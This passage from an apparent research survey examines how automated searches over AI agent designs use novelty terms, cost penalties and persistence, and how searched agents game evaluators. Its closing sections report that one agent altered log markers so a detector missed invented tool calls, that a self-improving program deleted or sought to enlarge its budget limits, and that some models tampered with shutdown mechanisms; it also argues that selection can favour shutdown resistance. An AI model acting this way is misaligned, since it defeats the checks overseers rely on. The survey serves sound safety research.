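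5. It returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

A design competes only with others in its own cell, so the search can keep an agent that often asks the user and solves 45 percent of tasks alongside one that never asks and solves 60 percent. The finished grid shows the best performance found for each way of working. Some cells may stay empty, either because no such design exists or because the search didn't find one. Mouret and Clune also expect that filling one cell will help fill others, since the easiest way to reach a good design in one cell may be to modify the best design from another.

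MAP-Elites does not protect behaviors that its descriptors don't measure. Within each cell it keeps only the highest-scoring agent, so an agent that has lost its command log but scores slightly higher will replace one that kept it.

### Letting a model judge what is new

Meta Agent Search relies on prompts to encourage novelty, without a descriptor or a distance measure. The proposer is told to write "interestingly new" agents and, in its first review, must replace any design it judges uninteresting. A language model may detect a kind of novelty that no one thought to measure, but the proposer is judging its own work, and the program has no separate test of whether the design is new. Hu and colleagues list quality-diversity methods only as future work.

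In one reported case, keeping unproven ideas seems to have helped. The feedback mechanism in the best ARC agent combined ideas that first appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which immediately led to high scores. This account comes from reading the designs in order, and the search was not rerun without those ideas.

El and colleagues measured how differently the agents from such searches behave. They listed each agent's scores on the search questions and calculated the cosine similarity between lists. With right-or-wrong scoring, the similarity is 1 if two agents solved exactly the same questions and 0 if they solved none of the same questions. They conclude that the agents often lack behavioral diversity. The version of the search that ignored earlier designs had the highest coverage, which is the share of questions that at least one of its agents answered correctly.

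The similarity figures are harder to interpret, because cosine similarity rises with the score. If two agents solve the same share of the questions and their successes are unrelated, their expected similarity is about equal to that share, or 0.3 for agents that solve 30 percent and 0.8 for agents that solve 80 percent. The version that showed the proposer every earlier design produced the least similar agents overall, but also the weakest. El and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and they found similar trends when they counted the questions on which two agents' results differed.

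Designs by AI agents also stay close to human ones. *When AI Designs AI* (2026), a study of agent-designed algorithms, found that 95.3 percent of the agents' choices for individual modules had already appeared in the human methods it collected, and that the agents kept returning to a small set of designs.

### Group-Evolving Agents

Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, added a measured novelty term to a search modeled on the Darwin Gödel Machine. An agent's descriptor is its list of passes and failures on a set of coding tasks. The distance between two agents is one minus the cosine similarity of their lists, and an agent's novelty, nov, is its mean distance from the four nearest agents. The program ranks the archive by

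score = α · √nov

where α is the share of tasks solved, and takes the top two agents as parents. Weng and colleagues describe novelty as a mild bias in this formula, but an agent with four times the novelty gets twice the score, the same benefit as solving twice as many tasks.

For each of the two parents, the program then collects the code changes made so far, the parent's attempt at a task it failed, the log of that attempt and the test result. OpenAI's o1 uses both sets of records to plan changes for each parent, and each parent edits its own code. This allows a tool invented in one branch to reach another, which cannot happen in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

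Weng and colleagues compared this system with a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that used the same models and produced the same number of agents. On Polyglot, this system's best agent scored 88.3 percent, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's best scored 68.3 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, the reported scores were 71.0 and 56.7 percent, respectively, but these seem to come from different sets of tasks. A score of 71.0 percent is possible on the benchmark's full 500 tasks (355 solved) but not on 60 tasks, while 56.7 percent is possible on 60 tasks (34 solved) but not on 500.

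The group system's best SWE-bench agent drew on 17 earlier agents, compared with nine for the baseline's best agent. It also had eight of the nine most useful tools the two searches discovered, while the baseline's best agent had five. In another test, the researchers inserted bugs into agents' code. The group system repaired them in 1.4 rounds on average, compared with 5.0 for the baseline. But each faulty agent in the group system had a working partner to learn from, so this test measured the effect of sharing between agents.

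Weng and colleagues introduced the novelty term and sharing together and did not test either one alone. The evidence on ancestors, tools and repairs mostly concerns sharing, so the results don't show that the novelty term helped.

Sharing may also reduce the diversity it depends on. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) describes an agent that switched to a standard mathematical construction after seeing another model's approach, while agents that could not see each other's work kept their different strategies. *DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lets branches develop separately and combines them later. Its archive keeps "specialists", agents that solve a task none of their siblings can, even if their overall scores are low. The program then merges the changes from several specialists and keeps the result only if it solves every task that any of them solved.

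### What a novelty term selects for

A novelty term selects for distance between descriptors, but the easiest way to increase that distance may not produce useful variety. If the descriptor is based on wording, a language model can increase the distance by renaming things. In *ABSTRAL*, Song, Yue and Pang (2026) found that models produce teams of agents with the same structure but different vocabulary. Their search therefore requires each new team to have role descriptions that differ in meaning from those of earlier teams, and a communication diagram that differs from each of theirs by at least three changes.

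With the first structure, a manager directing specialists, the best score on 40 bank-service tasks was 55 percent. It rose to 70 percent after two forced changes of design. A second run peaked at 65 percent. The later stages also had banking rules carried over from the earlier ones, so the new structures may not account for the whole gain.

A descriptor based on code would count a deleted safety check as a difference, just like a new tool. One based on tasks solved, as in Group-Evolving Agents, treats two agents as identical if they pass the same tasks, even if only one of them asks before deleting a user's files. This second kind of descriptor can also make a weaker agent look novel. If an agent's neighbors all solve the same 30 tasks and it solves only 20 of them, its distance from them is 0.18, even though it solves no task that they don't.

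A search preserves variety in how agents behave only if its descriptor measures behavior directly, for instance how often an agent asks before running an irreversible command. MAP-Elites would then keep both cautious and reckless agents. It would not select for caution, but a person could choose a cautious agent from the finished grid.

### Novelty and evaluator gaming

Rewarding novelty should reduce gaming by weakening the pressure to raise a flawed score. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single gamed solution with an inflated score can dominate parent selection and spread through the population. In MAP-Elites, such a solution is no more likely to become a parent than any other champion. But a search for unfamiliar behavior could also find more exploits, because it tries more things that the evaluator's designers never considered.

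Both effects can occur in one search, with the novelty term first helping an exploit get started and then slowing its spread. Suppose a search uses Weng and colleagues' formula, and every agent solves 30 of 60 tasks and shares 27 of them with each of the others. Each agent then scores 0.5 × √0.1, or 0.158. A new agent has the same overlap with the others but also passes six tasks that no other agent passes, by exploiting the grader. Its success rate is only 20 percent higher, but its score is 60 percent higher, at 0.253, because the exploit also makes it look novel. Once five agents have the exploit and any two of them share 33 of their 36 tasks, each scores only 0.173, about 10 percent above the original 0.158.

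The evidence for either argument is indirect. *SpecBench* (2026) measures gaming as the gap between coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. For OpenAI's Codex, the gap was largest under a search that always keeps the best-scoring candidate. That fits the first argument, but gaming occurred under more than one search method, and the comparison did not isolate the effect of novelty.

*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that gaming was more frequent and more subtle when a model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits. Whole-file rewrites allow more varied designs, so this fits the second argument, although the experiments varied the freedom to edit, not the reward for novelty. Similarly, *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for prompts that make a model misbehave, which rewarded variety in both attack style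 and type of harm. It reports that the search covered 27.63 percent more combinations of the two than earlier methods.

A search can also game the diversity measure. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model that was rewarded for giving correct and varied answers to math problems. The model learned to give the correct answer, then add random text. When the diversity reward depended on relevance, the model added text that was superficially related to the question. This happened while training a model's weights, but a search over scaffolds could exploit a descriptor based on wording in the same way.

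No published experiment has tested the two arguments by running the same agent search with and without a novelty term and measuring gaming in both. Both versions would need the same proposer, budget and editing rights, and someone would have to inspect every design for exploits. The number of different exploits found would show whether novelty uncovers more of them, and the share of parent designs containing an exploit would show whether novelty limits their spread. Measuring gaming before and after a single search would not be enough, because it can change for reasons unrelated to novelty. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), where the search selected agents by a numeric grade, gaming fell from 55 to 32 percent for unknown reasons.

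## Penalties for tokens, time and length

A search that scores only accuracy will keep a design that solves one more task at ten times the cost. El and colleagues found that agents designed this way tend to cost more than hand-designed ones. To prevent this, a search can subtract a weighted cost from the score, set a cost limit, or keep a range of designs from cheap and weak to expensive and strong.

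### SICA's exchange rates

Robeyns and colleagues use a weighted score to decide which version of their coding agent, SICA, makes the next edit:

U = 0.5 · score + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, cost / $10)) + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, time / 300 s))

The score runs from 0 to 1, and cost and time are measured per task. The program cancels any run that reaches 300 seconds and halves that run's utility, so unfinished work can still earn partial credit.

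Below the caps, a gain of one percentage point in accuracy counts as much as saving 20 cents or 6 seconds. The table applies the formula to the published averages for two successive versions of SICA, weighting its four benchmarks equally and ignoring timeouts.

| | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 50.25% | 52.75% |
| Cost per task | $1.84 | $2.70 |
| Time per task | 127 s | 148 s |
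| Accuracy term | 0.251 | 0.264 |
| Cost term | 0.204 | 0.183 |
| Time term | 0.144 | 0.126 |
| Utility | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The later version solved 38 percent of SWE-bench tasks, up from 22 percent, but its average accuracy rose by only 2.5 points, while the penalty for its extra cost and time was equivalent to 7.9 points. It would have needed an average accuracy of about 58 percent to score higher than its predecessor.

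The formula can also favor giving up over attempting a task. An agent that gives up immediately and spends nothing gets 0.5. An attempt that costs $2 and takes 120 seconds is therefore worth making only if its chance of success is above 30 percent. A run that produces a correct fix for $2 but hits the time limit gets 0.35, less than for giving up. SICA's SWE-bench score rose over the search, so its agents evidently did not learn to give up, but doing so on the hardest tasks would have earned them more under the formula.

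Between the first version and the last, the average cost per task fell from $1.91 to $1.70 and the time from 130 to 115 seconds, while token use rose from 240,000 to 300,000. A larger share of the tokens in the last version came from a cache, which made them cheaper and faster to process. Penalizing dollar cost is therefore not equivalent to penalizing token use. The cost varied between $1.58 and $2.70 from round to round, so its fall may be noise.

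### Limits and trade-off curves

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* instead sets a hard limit. The search maximizes the expected success rate while keeping average token use per task below a budget B. A design scores no higher for using only half the budget, so the limit creates no pressure to remove a check that fits within it. Once a design reaches the limit, however, a new feature can be added only if another part of the scaffold uses fewer tokens.

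The third approach compares designs on accuracy and resource use separately. One design *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both and better on one. The designs that no other design dominates form the *Pareto frontier*, which shows the best accuracy found at each level of resource use. SoL-Pi, one of the systems the framework paper describes, keeps only edits that advance the frontier of tasks solved against tokens used.

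Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmony Harness* that a frontier can include designs that no weighted sum would choose. Suppose three designs solve 40, 48 and 60 percent of tasks at costs of $1, $6 and $11. None dominates another, since each more expensive design solves more tasks. If the search subtracts λ percentage points per dollar, no value of λ selects the middle design, because it beats the cheap one only when λ is below 1.6 and the expensive one only when λ is above 2.4.

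Yu and colleagues therefore score each design by its largest weighted shortfall from the best value seen on any objective:

g = max over j of λⱼ · |zⱼ − fⱼ|

where fⱼ is the design's value on objective j, zⱼ the best value found so far, and λⱼ the weight. With weights of 1 per accuracy point and 2.4 per dollar, the three designs have shortfalls of 20, 12 and 24, so the middle one wins. Their system runs several such comparisons at once with different weights, though its two objectives are working code and secure code, not cost.

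*MoFlow* (Lu, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) searches over workflows with five objectives: accuracy, consistency, robustness, cost and latency. Each node of the search tree stores a set of achievable trade-offs. A user can supply weights after the search and look up a suitable workflow, whereas a search on a weighted sum has to start again whenever the weights change. The two versions of MoFlow covered 10.9 and 12.8 percent more of the space of possible trade-offs than the best of six competitors, even though the competitors ran again for every set of weights. But the lookup uses a weighted sum, so it would still never return the middle design in the example above.

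### Searches with and without a cost objective

The agentic supernet of Zhang and colleagues samples a design for each question and maximizes U − λC, where U is performance, C is token cost and λ is at most 0.01. During training, it samples four designs per question and weights each by its share of their combined success, minus λ times its share of their combined cost. Because λ is so small, success affects the weights far more than cost does, and cost matters mainly in choosing between designs that all succeed.

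In *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution*, Ding, Cheshmi and colleagues (2026) searched for programs that store past conversations and retrieve what a model needs to answer questions about them. On each of two benchmarks, they ran the search once for accuracy alone and once with accuracy and cost as separate objectives. The table lists their results alongside the supernet's, with costs per 1,000 questions.

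| Search and benchmark | Without cost objective | With cost objective |
|---|---|---|
| Supernet, programming | 92.94% at $1.38 | 92.85% at $1.01 |
| Supernet, mathematics | 51.19% at $1.28 | 51.82% at $0.86 |
| Memory programs, LoCoMo | 87.94% at $7.21 | 85.18% at $2.03 |
| Memory programs, LongMemEval | 77.00% at $52.84 | 72.25% at $5.76 |

The supernet's cost fell by about 30 percent, and its accuracy barely changed. Removing its early exit for easy questions raised the cost of programming tasks to $1.67, a larger increase than removing the cost term caused.

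In the memory experiments, the savings were larger and accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points. The accuracy-only program for LongMemEval had a model take notes on every past conversation in advance, which accounted for about 92 percent of its cost. The cost-aware program kept the raw conversations, found relevant passages by keyword, and called a model only when a question arrived. LongMemEval has only one question per history, so the notes are never reused. In ordinary use they could be, and the saving would probably be smaller. Ding and colleagues also warn that repeating the search could produce different programs.

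The cost-aware program sometimes held up better after a change of model. When Ding and colleagues moved the LoCoMo programs from GPT-4.1 mini to a Qwen model, the cost-aware program scored 81.33 percent and the accuracy-only program scored 78.58 percent. The difference came from questions about time, because the cost-aware program converted phrases such as "last week" into dates before passing the evidence on, while the accuracy-only program left the conversion to the answering model, and the Qwen model often got it wrong.

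*EvoFlow* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also treats cost and accuracy as separate objectives, but keeps a population of 15 workflows instead of choosing one. The program compares each new workflow with the five closest to it in cost and subject, then deletes whichever of the six does worst on the two objectives together. As in MAP-Elites, a cheap workflow competes mainly with other cheap ones. On mathematics problems, the final population ranged from 38.7 percent accuracy at $0.00018 per question to 72.57 percent at $0.0037, about 20 times the price.

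EvoFlow solved 72.9 percent of the problems for $0.51, while AFlow's best result was 66.4 percent for $2.62. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cost objective, because EvoFlow could mix four models and AFlow used one at a time. A plain call to the strongest of those four models solved 63.8 percent for about $0.03.

### Short programs and fast programs

These penalties resemble two older ideas about which of many possible programs to prefer. A *simplicity prior* gives a program of l bits a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Schmidhuber proposed an alternative, the *speed prior*, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). His later paper *The New AI* contrasts the two as preferences for the shortest and the fastest way of describing an object. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) gives the measure of complexity behind the speed prior:

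Kt(x) = min over programs p that output x of [ l(p) + log₂ t(p, x) ]

Here l(p) is the length of the program and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes to produce x. Doubling the running time counts the same as adding one bit of length. A 100-bit program that needs 2⁴⁰ steps has a total of 140, while a 120-bit program that needs 2¹⁰ steps has a total of 130. The speed prior therefore favors the second program, although the simplicity prior favors the first because it is shorter.

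*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) argues that a preference for short programs affects whether training produces a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned program that itself searches for the actions that best meet some objective. Its example is a program that must find its way through one long maze. A general method for finding a path through any maze is shorter than a list of every turn in that maze. Selection for short programs may therefore produce a program that searches, even though training included only one maze.

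A time penalty should have the opposite effect. Searching at run time takes computation, so a penalty favors programs whose training has already worked out what to do. The variety of tasks pulls the other way, which Hubinger and colleagues illustrate with a toy model. Training has a total of P bits of optimization to spend on N tasks that each need a different solution. It can spend f(x) bits on building a program that does x bits of search for itself, and divide the rest among the tasks. Each task then receives

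(P − f(x)) / N + x

An extra bit of run-time search is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than N bits from training. N rises with the variety of tasks, so more varied tasks favor more search.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that a time penalty makes mesa-optimizers less likely to appear, but that if one appears anyway, the penalty favors one that pursues a proxy for its designers' goal. Working out what the designers wanted may take a lot of computation, and a simpler proxy saves time. A coding agent might likewise check only whether the existing tests pass, because working out whether its fix does what the user asked for would take longer. The paper's argument is theoretical and isn't tested with experiments.

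### How far the analogy holds

The number of tokens a model writes at run time is a reasonable proxy for its computation time, since each token takes roughly the same amount of computation. But a token penalty doesn't count ordinary code. Ding and colleagues' cost measure excludes local computation, so a memory program could try a million options in Python without being penalized. A token penalty might therefore move the work of trying options from the model's reasoning into the scaffold's code without reducing it. SICA's time limit would count the time spent on either.

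The penalties also grow differently. In SICA's formula, going from 10 to 20 seconds adds the same penalty as going from 200 to 210. Under the speed prior, it adds the same penalty as going from 100 to 200, so a slow program's penalty rises little when it becomes slightly slower.

Scaffold length corresponds less well to description length. Xu's searches began from a 49-line scaffold, but that count leaves out the model. A model with 35 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 560 billion bits. If the model is frozen, every design in the search shares those bits, so they cancel out when designs are compared. A length penalty then reflects how much each scaffold adds to the model, which is a poor measure of how simple the whole agent is.

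For the maze, the shortest scaffold might be one line telling the model to find the way out. The model's weights then determine whether it searches for a path, recalls a rule or guesses, and the penalty cannot change the weights. A frozen model that can already plan keeps that ability in every scaffold. A token penalty can only limit how much planning the agent does on each run.

A weaker version of the maze argument may still apply, because a short scaffold has less room for rules that fit individual benchmark tasks. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* credits limits on complexity for the gains that RRSI's restricted search carried over to other benchmarks. Most searches penalize length only indirectly. A long instruction adds to the input every time the scaffold calls the model, so a 500-token rule in an agent that makes 40 calls uses 20,000 tokens per task. Code that never enters the prompt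 does not add these tokens.

The two priors also rank every possible program, whereas a penalty on tokens, time or length in an agent search cannot produce a simpler method that the proposer never generates.

### What a token charge removes

A penalty on resource use favors removing any part of an agent that adds less to the score than the penalty takes away. With SICA's penalties, an extra attempt that costs 40 cents and takes 30 seconds has to raise accuracy by 7 points to offset them. A final check must likewise turn enough failures into passes. A check that only prevents harm the benchmark doesn't measure adds nothing to the score. Such a check might disappear by accident in a search for accuracy alone, but a token penalty favors agents without it. A tight limit on steps can do the same, even under a paired test like that of So and colleagues.

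The most direct measurements of what is lost when output is shortened come from research on models' written reasoning. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found that longer reasoning contained more checking relative to the steps that supported the solution (correlation 0.53), so shortening it should reduce checking first. *ConPress* (2026) found this pattern in models trained to reason more briefly. The text after a model reached its solution shrank more than the text before it, and accuracy fell only slightly. Most of the lost checking evidently made no difference to answers on those benchmarks, but the same checks could matter more where even a rare error would be serious.

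Shorter reasoning can keep the checks that matter. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares how two models trained for brevity handled one mathematics problem. One mistakenly swapped two variables and kept returning to the resulting contradiction, using 9,559 tokens. The other used 2,754 tokens and still checked all six candidate pairs of numbers. Over 16 attempts, the first model was right 13 times and the second was right every time.

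A penalty on total length treats these two kinds of text the same. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) criticizes training methods that reward short responses as a whole for this reason, and says they often achieve little compression or cause accuracy to collapse. A scaffold search that receives a single figure for each run's resource use has the same limitation, although a proposer that reads the logs may be able to identify redundant steps.

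These reasoning studies changed models' weights or examined their text, and no published scaffold search appears to have made equivalent measurements. The supernet comparison reports only accuracy and cost. Ding and colleagues report where model calls occur, and their cost-aware programs made 90 percent fewer calls on LongMemEval and 40 percent fewer on LoCoMo. But they do not count how often each program checks its evidence, how many attempts it makes, or how much reasoning it leaves for a person to read. It is also unknown whether penalizing agents for time makes them search less or rely more on quick proxies for their goal.

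## Selection for persistence

Without a penalty on tokens or time, nothing in a search favors agents that give up. Persistence can mean that an agent keeps working on a task after a failure, that a feature survives many rounds of self-editing, or that an agent resists being stopped or redirected. *Goal persistence*, a tendency to keep pursuing an aim despite obstacles, instructions to stop or changes to the system, can involve all three, but they arise in different ways, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

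### When another attempt pays

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt at a task and has a reliable way to check whether it succeeded. At least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, as with the retry loop described earlier. The table uses p = 0.2, counts a success as 1 and subtracts 0.05 for each attempt.

| Attempts | Chance of success | Value after the charge |
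|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 49% | 0.34 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.42 |
| 7 | 79% | 0.44 |
| 9 | 87% | 0.42 |
| 15 | 96% | 0.21 |

If attempts carry no penalty, every extra one raises the expected score, so there is no reason to stop. A penalty of 5 points per attempt makes seven attempts the best choice, because an eighth adds only 4.2 points to the chance of success.

This calculation assumes the agent is penalized for all k attempts, for instance because it runs them in parallel. An agent that makes one attempt at a time and stops when it succeeds is penalized only for the attempts it makes. After each failure, the next attempt still has a 20 percent chance of success and a penalty of 0.05, so the agent should keep trying until it succeeds. Giving up makes sense only if failures are evidence that the task is too hard. If half of all tasks are impossible, then after five failures the next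 attempt has a 4.9 percent chance of success, just too low to justify the 0.05 penalty. For such an agent, a cost penalty favors giving up only if the search set contains tasks the agent is unlikely to solve.

The accuracy of the check matters as much as the number of attempts. If the check also passes one wrong answer in ten, the agent succeeds only 71 percent of the time even with unlimited attempts, because it sometimes submits a wrong answer before it finds a right one.

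In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeated attempts improve scores on command-line tasks, using three models and a fixed scaffold. When the model itself chose the best of five attempts, the average score rose from 68.2 to 72.3 percent. When they used the benchmark's own tests to choose, it rose from 67.6 to 82.0 percent. If attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed over 99 percent of the time at a 67.6 percent success rate, so the model must often fail the same tasks repeatedly.

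The same experiment included a search that revised the scaffold over five rounds, also with access to the test results. The best scaffold scored 69.7 percent in a single attempt, but the search solved 79.0 percent of tasks in at least one of its five attempts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gains from such searches come largely from making several attempts. In this case the repeated attempts came from the search loop, so the result doesn't show that the scaffolds themselves had become more persistent.

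### Stopping too early

Several searches have corrected agents' tendency to stop too early. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine writes up to three candidate fixes and chooses among them. Other scaffolds have gained a *completion check*, which tests an agent's claim to be finished before the task ends.

The 49-line scaffold that Xu's models started from ended a task as soon as the model replied without calling a tool. It neither saved that reply to a file nor sent it to the user, so the task often ended with nothing delivered. In the second round, three of the four models added a check that returns the reply to the model and asks it to confirm that it delivered the required outputs. GPT-5.6 Sol later turned this into an independent review, which clears the conversation and leaves only the original task and the files. It argued in its notes that a model rechecking its work with the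 full history in view tends to repeat its original reasoning. Xu did not test the checks separately. For the three models that added them, the share of runs ending in a wrong answer stayed about the same or rose.

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trace the history of one completion check in *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*. Their search records each fault it diagnoses, the edits meant to fix that fault, and the results. In round 6 of a search on command-line tasks, it diagnosed premature completion and added a check that rejects an agent's claim to be finished if the agent's commands failed or never ran. On two of the tasks, successes rose from one run in five to all five. The check lets the agent finish after a set number of rejections in a row, so that an agent whose work is done cannot be blocked indefinitely.

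Yu and colleagues then continued the search on a newer benchmark, where it found another form of early stopping. On a task about routing optical waveguides, the agent found a valid layout, ran the supplied validity test and finished, although the score depended on the layout's quality. The search added an instruction to verify that the agent "has not stopped at the first feasible solution". Two rounds later it added a rule that blocked completion once in such cases. It accepted both edits, but neither fixed either of its two target tasks. Later edits removed the block and kept the instruction. In a parallel search without the record of past edits, the proposer twice had to repair the completion check because agents could not finish.

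The scaffold in Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026), *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization*, can either prolong a run or push the agent to finish it. It rejects an empty fix once. It also holds back the first nonempty submission and prompts the agent to check function names against the project's code and tests. When the step or time limit approaches, it prompts the agent to submit the best fix it has. The starting scaffold submitted nothing if the agent ran out of steps, so ending a run in time can also raise the score.

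### Stopping too late

Searches also keep edits that make agents less persistent. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang and colleagues report that after 50 tool calls, the scaffold for MiniMax M2.5 tells the agent that it appears stuck and should take the smallest remaining step instead of repeating the failed approach. Qwen3.5's scaffold forbids more than three exploration steps in a row without a change or a decision, and forbids retrying a failed command unchanged.

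Selection for a higher score doesn't always produce longer runs, because it favors another step only where that step tends to help. In *StarHarness* (2026), which searched over scaffolds for business software tasks, success on a 103-task benchmark rose from 23.3 to 43.7 percent while the average number of turns fell from 18.12 to 9.87. On another benchmark, the evolved agent did worse on some tasks because it kept looking for earlier causes after it should have stopped.

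Checks meant to prevent early stopping can also grow until they do damage. *SEAGym* (2026), a test environment for agents that rewrite themselves, describes a search that kept strengthening its agent's self-verification. One update added a reminder before each model reply so that the scaffold could intervene before the agent submitted too early. The code that inserted these reminders eventually used the wrong message format, and all 20 runs in round 20 ended in an error.

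Designers also add limits. Zhang and colleagues gave every execution in the Darwin Gödel Machine a strict time limit. They also told o1, which proposes the changes, not to use "while True" loops in the agent's code, because these can leave an agent stuck. The time limit applies even if o1 or the coding agent doesn't follow this instruction.

A time limit also lets the score penalize excessive persistence. In Xu's experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to deliver in time on 22 of 34 tasks with images or video because it kept viewing them. In a further stage of the search, it capped the number of images it could view and set itself a delivery deadline, and the timeouts on those tasks disappeared. But a time limit cannot correct a design if the acceptance gate does not depend on the score, and Xu's did not. As GPT-5.6 Luna's scaffold got worse under that gate, its timeouts rose from 6 to 31 percent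 of runs.

### Features that survive self-editing

If each edit has an independent chance d of breaking a feature, and nothing removes the broken designs, the feature survives n edits with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. On SWE-bench, 51.3 percent of the Darwin Gödel Machine's children could still edit code. At that rate, an unfiltered line of agents would have only about a 2 percent chance of keeping that ability through six edits. Yet every agent in the archive can edit code, because the program admits only children that pass an editing test. Biologists call this *purifying selection*, which preserves a trait by removing the individuals that lose it.

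In the versions with a fixed proposer or no archive, the share was only 32.5 percent, but these versions applied the same test, so every agent they kept could still edit code. The percentages therefore measure how often an edit breaks an agent, not how often a line of agents permanently loses that ability.

A feature that no test covers lacks this protection. With a 2 percent chance of loss at each edit, it would survive six edits 89 percent of the time but 50 edits only 36 percent. Crediting an agent for its descendants' results adds some protection for features whose loss harms later generations.

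Unused features can survive because no one edits them. When Yu and colleagues moved their scaffold to the newer benchmark, it kept a routine that detects when the model refuses a task on safety grounds, although no task there triggered it. The search did remove some conditions from the completion check when they no longer applied, so whether an unused feature stays depends largely on which parts the proposer happens to revise. Harmful features can last too. Roesner and Kohno (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that a flaw planted early often survives later self-edits.

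### Resistance to being stopped

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out a definition by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who asks for agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button and don't try to prevent or cause the press. The paper replaces the button with any shutdown request and makes the requirement depend on the circumstances, because the desirable response may vary. An agent can fail by ignoring a request or by preventing one from being made, for instance by disabling the channel it would arrive through.

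The usual argument for expecting resistance starts from goals. As *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains, continuing to operate is useful for almost any objective, so a sufficiently goal-directed system has a reason to avoid being stopped. A selection argument can do without the goals. Suppose a stop request arrives in a fraction q of scoring runs. One design obeys it and gets an average score of s₀ on those runs, while another carries on and gets its usual average, s. If the designs are otherwise equal, the second scores higher by

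q · (s − s₀)

With q = 0.1, s = 0.5 and s₀ = 0, the advantage is 5 percentage points, or three tasks in 60. A greedy gate would keep the resistant design more often than not, even if the behavior had arisen by accident.

The advantage disappears if no one interrupts agents during scoring (q = 0) or if stopping doesn't lower the score (s₀ = s). The proposer must also produce a design that avoids interruption, and that design must not lose more by avoiding it than it gains. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes similar assumptions in a theorem about agents that plan to maximize reward. Shutting down yields zero reward forever, and another action lets the agent replace its future rewards with a higher constant. The theorem states that no single reward function can make such an agent meet all five of the paper's criteria for accepting correction in every environment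 of this kind. But a search over designs need not produce agents that plan to maximize reward.

Ordinary coding benchmarks contain no requests to stop, so they create no direct pressure to resist such requests. But time limits do interrupt agents during scoring, which often lowers the score. Designs adapted to limits they could not change, as with GPT-5.6 Sol's delivery deadline. Some tried to change limits written in text or code they could edit. The self-improving program in STOP deleted limits on its budget, and Fu and colleagues' system proposed longer time limits. These cases fit the selection argument, but no one tested whether selection caused them, and a time limit differs from a person's request to stop.

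Resistance could also arise as a side effect of persistence at tasks. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that an agent must overcome setbacks to be useful on long projects, but may then treat a shutdown order as one more obstacle. Like the earlier example of retries that build up over several rounds, this could happen without any interruptions during scoring.

No published study appears to have tested whether agents produced by a design search resist being stopped more than the agents they came from. Existing shutdown tests examine single models. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for example, replays records of agents at work and inserts shutdown requests at different points. It cites earlier work in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to complete an unfinished task. To measure the effect of a search, an experimenter would keep the model fixed and send the same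 shutdown requests to the starting agent and its descendants.

Live runs would be needed because the scaffold can change what happens after the model responds. Suppose a user asks an agent to stop, and the model agrees in a message without a tool call. A completion check like the one in Xu's scaffolds would return that message to the model with a question about whether it had delivered the required outputs. The model might repeat that it had stopped or go back to work.

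## How searched designs game their evaluators

A design can falsely raise its measured score by changing the records that the evaluator reads, finding the answers, writing what a model judge rates highly, or carrying solutions to the search tasks in its own code. It can also benefit from a scoring bug that nobody set out to exploit. Researchers have seen all of these in searches over agents, prompts or programs, but know much less about how often each happens.

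### A search to stop invented tool calls

In a separate run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the agent's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In very long conversations, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one log it reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, although it had run none of them.

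To detect imitated tool calls, the scaffold wrote special markers into its log whenever the agent used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it earned one point if the log had no imitated calls, and a second if it had also used tools in all its calls to the model. The final score was the average across tasks, from 0 to 2. Zhang and colleagues considered three tasks enough because a fault that appears in one is likely to appear in others. The agents could not see the checking functions while they edited their code.

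In a run of 150 iterations, Agent 96 reached 1.67, the second-highest score. Changes in its lineage first improved the logging, so that the scaffold could better distinguish real tool calls from invented ones. Later changes added several remedies, including one that deleted an invented call from the output when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues found no gaming and judged that the agent had solved the problem to some extent. The deletion keeps a false test report out of the output, though the model may still write one.

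Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. The second replaced the markers with a new record format, despite instructions not to change them. The fault remained, but the detector missed it because it searched for markers that the scaffold no longer wrote. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a "structured format". Zhang and colleagues add that gaming was more frequent when agents could see the checking functions, but they give no counts.

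### Dropped limits and a scoring bug

STOP, the self-improving program described earlier, had limits on how often it could call the model and the scoring function. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce these limits, most early programs stayed within them anyway. Programs that exceeded them performed better, so the improver selected those. At least one proposed program tried to create a new model object with a larger allowance.

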